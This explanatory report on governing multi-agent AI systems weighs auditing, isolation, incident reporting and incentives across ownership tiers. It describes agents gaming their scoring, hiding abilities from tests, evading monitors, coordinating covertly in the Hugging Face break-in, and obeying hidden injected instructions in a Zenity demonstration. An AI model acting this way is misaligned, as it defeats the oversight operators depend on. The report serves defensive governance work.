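As a population of agents grows, the cost of auditing per agent can fall or rise, depending on what the auditor is looking for. Suppose one agent in 100 has a fault that an auditor would notice by examining that agent alone. A random sample of 300 agents has about a 95 per cent chance or more of including a faulty one, whether the population is 1,000 or a million. But if just two agents are colluding, the chance that the sample includes both falls from 9 per cent in the smaller population to about one in 11 million in the larger. A regulator with a fixed budget can therefore keep checking for individual faults as the population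 grows, but it needs clues about which agents might be colluding.

Incident reports can provide such clues, and they also become cheaper per agent, because many operators can reuse one rebuilt incident.

Human review, by contrast, needs more reviewers as the number of agents grows. Gradient Institute recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the work exceeds it, the owner must slow the system, pause less important agents or add reviewers. For example, if a reviewer can properly check 200 actions a day and each agent takes five a day that need checking, one reviewer can oversee 40 agents, and 1,000 agents need 25 reviewers. Without such a limit, the owner could keep adding agents while the reviewers approved actions faster and less carefully.

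### What weakens when agents adapt

Simulated testing and selective reproduction are the most vulnerable to adaptation, because their results can keep looking good after the methods have stopped working. Gradient Institute points out that one example is enough to show that an agent has a dangerous ability, but tests cannot rule the ability out if the agent has a reason to hide it.

A limit on what an agent can reach or spend is harder to evade, because the agent can't remove it by behaving well during a test and has to find a real gap. But gaps can appear while agents work. Gradient Institute describes a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs in which hidden instructions made an agent open a new chat connection and accept messages from an attacker's bot. A map of the agent's contacts drawn up the day before would not have shown that connection. Allowing agents to connect only to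 services on an approved list would address this weakness but make them less flexible.

### One owner, several owners, or none in common

The Australian framework has three tiers, based on the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules and use shared systems, much as airlines from different countries fly under international standards. Open environments have no central authority, and any common standards are voluntary.

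The next table is a judgement about what remains usable in each tier. It is based partly on the controls the framework lists, but the framework does not rank the six routes.

| Route | One owner | Several owners with common rules | No common rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated testing | Test all the real agents together | Joint tests, if the agreement requires them | Test against imagined counterparts |
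| Auditing | Read every log | Join logs through shared identities | Read one's own logs and public records |
| Incident reporting | Collect reports internally | Require members to report | Rely on volunteers and the law |
| Network design | Redraw the whole network | Control the shared channels | Restrict one's own agents' contacts |
| Rules and incentives | Set goals and permissions | Fine or suspend agents, or pause trading | Refuse risky dealings; rely on the law |
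| Selective reproduction | Choose every successor | Choose which agents to admit | Choose among one's own agents |
| Limits on copying | Issue permits and budgets | Agree on permits with providers | Limit one's own agents; rely on providers |

When agents have several owners, most of the routes depend on the agreement between those owners, including how it defines its terms. In an example from Gradient Institute, a buyer's agent orders 18 units of coffee for delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July. Both agents fill in the shared form correctly, so testing either one alone would find nothing wrong. Testing them together could reveal the mismatch, and agreed definitions of the unit and date format would remove it.

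Competitors can sometimes share enough information to make joint safeguards work. The framework mentions a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Purchasing firms could similarly share their agents' multipliers but not their customers' names.

Voluntary restraint is less promising. Gradient Institute argues that shared rules have to enforce limits on the use of a common resource. This is a reason to prefer network controls and automatic penalties over relying on agents to be considerate.

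Where there are no common rules, a firm can restrict its agent to a narrow job, such as answering questions from a product catalogue, and give it no tools that could do serious harm. Or it can let the agent deal more freely with others that have adopted the same voluntary standards. Firms can do the first now, but the second depends on identity and reputation systems that are mostly immature.

According to the framework, an organisation chooses its tier by deciding where to deploy its agents. It also includes a warning that a firm may build a help desk for people and later find that a customer is using an agent to contact it. The system then includes an agent the firm does not control, so the firm has left the single-owner tier without deciding to. A firm that relies on single-owner safeguards should therefore keep checking whether its customers and suppliers have started using agents.

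### What the routes need from one another

Selective reproduction needs audits or tests to measure the trait it selects for. Audits need logs that reliably identify each agent by name. Simulations need records of past incidents so that testers can include hazards they would not have thought of. Fines and reputations work only if owners cannot return under new names. An incident report about someone else's agent is also of little use if nobody can find the owner.

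Identity systems should therefore come early. Gradient Institute reports that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, the social network for agents. If those were all the owners, each had about 88 agents on average. A reputation system that treated every account as an independent source would be easy to fool. Let's Encrypt, a free service, solved a similar problem for encrypted websites by issuing certificates automatically, but nobody runs an equivalent for agents.

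The framework suggests that each firm sign its own part of a shared log. The signature identifies the firm and commits it to that account of events, but doesn't prove that the account is true. If the sender's and receiver's signed records of a message differ, the auditor knows that at least one of them is wrong.

Testers need data from incidents to make simulations realistic, but one purpose of simulation is to prevent those incidents. Near misses can help, though Gradient Institute notes that companies rarely share the subtle failures they discover internally. For systems with one owner, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing in stages that gradually increase the harm a failure could do. In these stages, testers can combine simulations with data from real use and with red-teaming, in which people deliberately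 attack the system. They can then use small failures from each stage to make the next round of simulations more realistic. If a system had many owners, someone would also have to persuade them all to move through the stages together.

Routes can also undermine each other. The framework advises owners to keep safety monitors' scores out of any reward or training signal, because agents could otherwise learn to evade the monitors. Selective reproduction rewards agents for good scores, so developers have another reason to keep a second set of tests out of the selection.

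Expiry dates cause a smaller conflict. Gradient Institute observes that credentials needing frequent renewal do not suit long-running agents.

### Three checks with one weakness

Suppose a harmful action must get past three checks, each of which misses 20 per cent of cases. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent.

Now suppose that one shared cause defeats all three checks in 10 per cent of cases. If each still misses 20 per cent overall, each must miss about 11 per cent of the remaining cases. The chance that all three miss is then

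0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ = 0.101,

or about 10 per cent. This is almost 13 times the independent figure, although each check looks exactly as good as before when tested alone.

Adding a fourth check with the same weakness would lower the 10.1 per cent only to about 10.0. Halving the frequency of the shared cause would lower the figure to about 5.4 per cent. A check that missed half of all cases, though worse than any of the other three, would lower it to about 5.1 per cent if its misses were independent of theirs. An owner choosing another check should therefore give more weight to the causes of its failures than to their frequency.

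One shared cause of failure is using the same or similar models. A study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, cited by Gradient Institute, found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Using different models does not remove every shared cause. In the incident with the invented contact list, the false belief spread among agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models because they all trusted the same file. Similarly, three auditors who rely on one log could all be misled if an agent can edit it.

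An owner can measure how much the checks' misses overlap by sending 100 known bad cases through all three checks. If each check misses 20 cases and the misses are unrelated, about one case should get past all of them. If ten get through, the checks probably share a weakness, and the owner can examine those ten to find it.

Extra checks also produce extra false alarms. If each of three independent checks wrongly stops 5 per cent of legitimate actions, together they stop about 14 per cent. It makes sense to use the full set only for actions that are hard to undo.

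Combining isolation, audits of randomly chosen agents and incident reports from outsiders is promising because they tend to fail for different reasons. Isolation fails when agents find a channel the designers didn't know about. Auditors may still see signs of that channel in an agent's records, and a victim outside the company can report harm even if every internal log is incomplete.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

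The break-in lets us compare the routes on one real event. The entries below are judgements, because nobody has rerun the whole event with different safeguards.

| Route | Could it have prevented the attack? | Could it have detected the trouble sooner? | Could it have shortened the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated testing | Perhaps, through a smaller trial | No | No |
| Auditing | Yes, if someone acted on early findings | Yes | Yes, if auditors could stop the run |
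| Incident reporting | Perhaps, through a near-miss report | Perhaps | Perhaps, by identifying the owner sooner |
| Network design | Yes, if the isolation had worked | Yes, through alarms on new connections | Yes, by cutting off the message board |
| Rules and incentives | Perhaps, by removing the reason to cheat | No | Perhaps, through an automatic pause |
| Selective reproduction | Unlikely | No | No |
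| Limits on copying | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |

Network design looks strongest here because the agents needed a shared place to coordinate. OpenAI had already chosen this route by intending each agent to work alone. That choice was sound, but the implementation failed. Someone should have been testing during the run whether the agents were actually isolated.

Routine audits could have done this. If OpenAI launched 40,000 agents, about 3 per cent of them (roughly 1,200) used the message board, and a random sample of 100 agents' records would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that did. At the investigators' later rate of about $333 per agent, examining the sample would have cost about $33,000. Auditors would have needed a larger sample early on, when fewer agents used the board, and they would have had to realise that the messages mattered.

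Agents had been using similar boards since May, so a near-miss report could have given OpenAI weeks of warning if somebody had noticed the boards. A smaller trial might also have revealed the habit, as Wang and colleagues' rebuilt version did, but a tester might have dismissed the messages as harmless.

Better incentives could have removed much of the motive. Many of the tasks were impossible, so giving agents credit for correctly reporting an impossible task would have rewarded honesty, but OpenAI would have needed a way to check those reports. Explaining the scoring might also have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents were mainly trying to learn how they were scored. However, the explanation would also have told them that their methods weren't checked, which would have made it easier to cheat in the test.

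Selective reproduction would have been too slow to help during the attack, though retiring the model afterwards could reduce the chance of another. Limits on copying would have had little effect, because OpenAI itself started the agents. A smaller run would have left fewer agents to recruit but would not have changed the agents' reasons for recruiting.

These judgements would change if the same agents had belonged to a hundred firms. Each firm could still have isolated and audited its own agents, but none could have stopped the whole group. The host of the message board would have been best placed to act, because it could have shut down the board without asking the firms. An incident office would also have been more valuable, since each firm might otherwise have thought that only its own agents were misbehaving.

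### What experts would do first

According to Gradient Institute, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, backed by more than 30 countries, emphasises that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail. This supports prioritising automatic safeguards over those that need a person to act.

Gradient Institute lists different unsolved problems for each tier instead of giving one ranking. For a single owner, the problems include better tests of whole systems, keeping agents' reasoning readable, and sharing data on failures. For several owners, the problems are compatible standards and places where agents from different firms can be tested together. In open environments, they include trusted identities, reputations that are hard to fake, and emergency stops that work across platforms.

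Like this list, the research call that Google DeepMind announced in June 2026 includes test environments, identity, reputation and oversight. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry instead prioritize control over reproduction, because they fear that selection could eventually escape human direction. Gradient Institute also describes runaway copying as a risk, but places it at the edge of what firms deploying agents can control and leaves much of the problem to AI developers and safety researchers.

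The experts disagree partly because they are addressing different audiences. A firm buying agents this year can limit their permissions, but a ban on releasing self-replicating agents would have to come from governments. The experts also have different dangers in mind. Better test environments would help with the runaway component market but would do little about a lineage that was already outside its owner's control.

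Responsibility is especially unclear for emergency stops. Gradient Institute says no standards body has brought together the operators who would have to coordinate a stop. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have after interrupting a shared service to stop a failure from spreading. An operator afraid of being sued might wait too long to use even a working stop.
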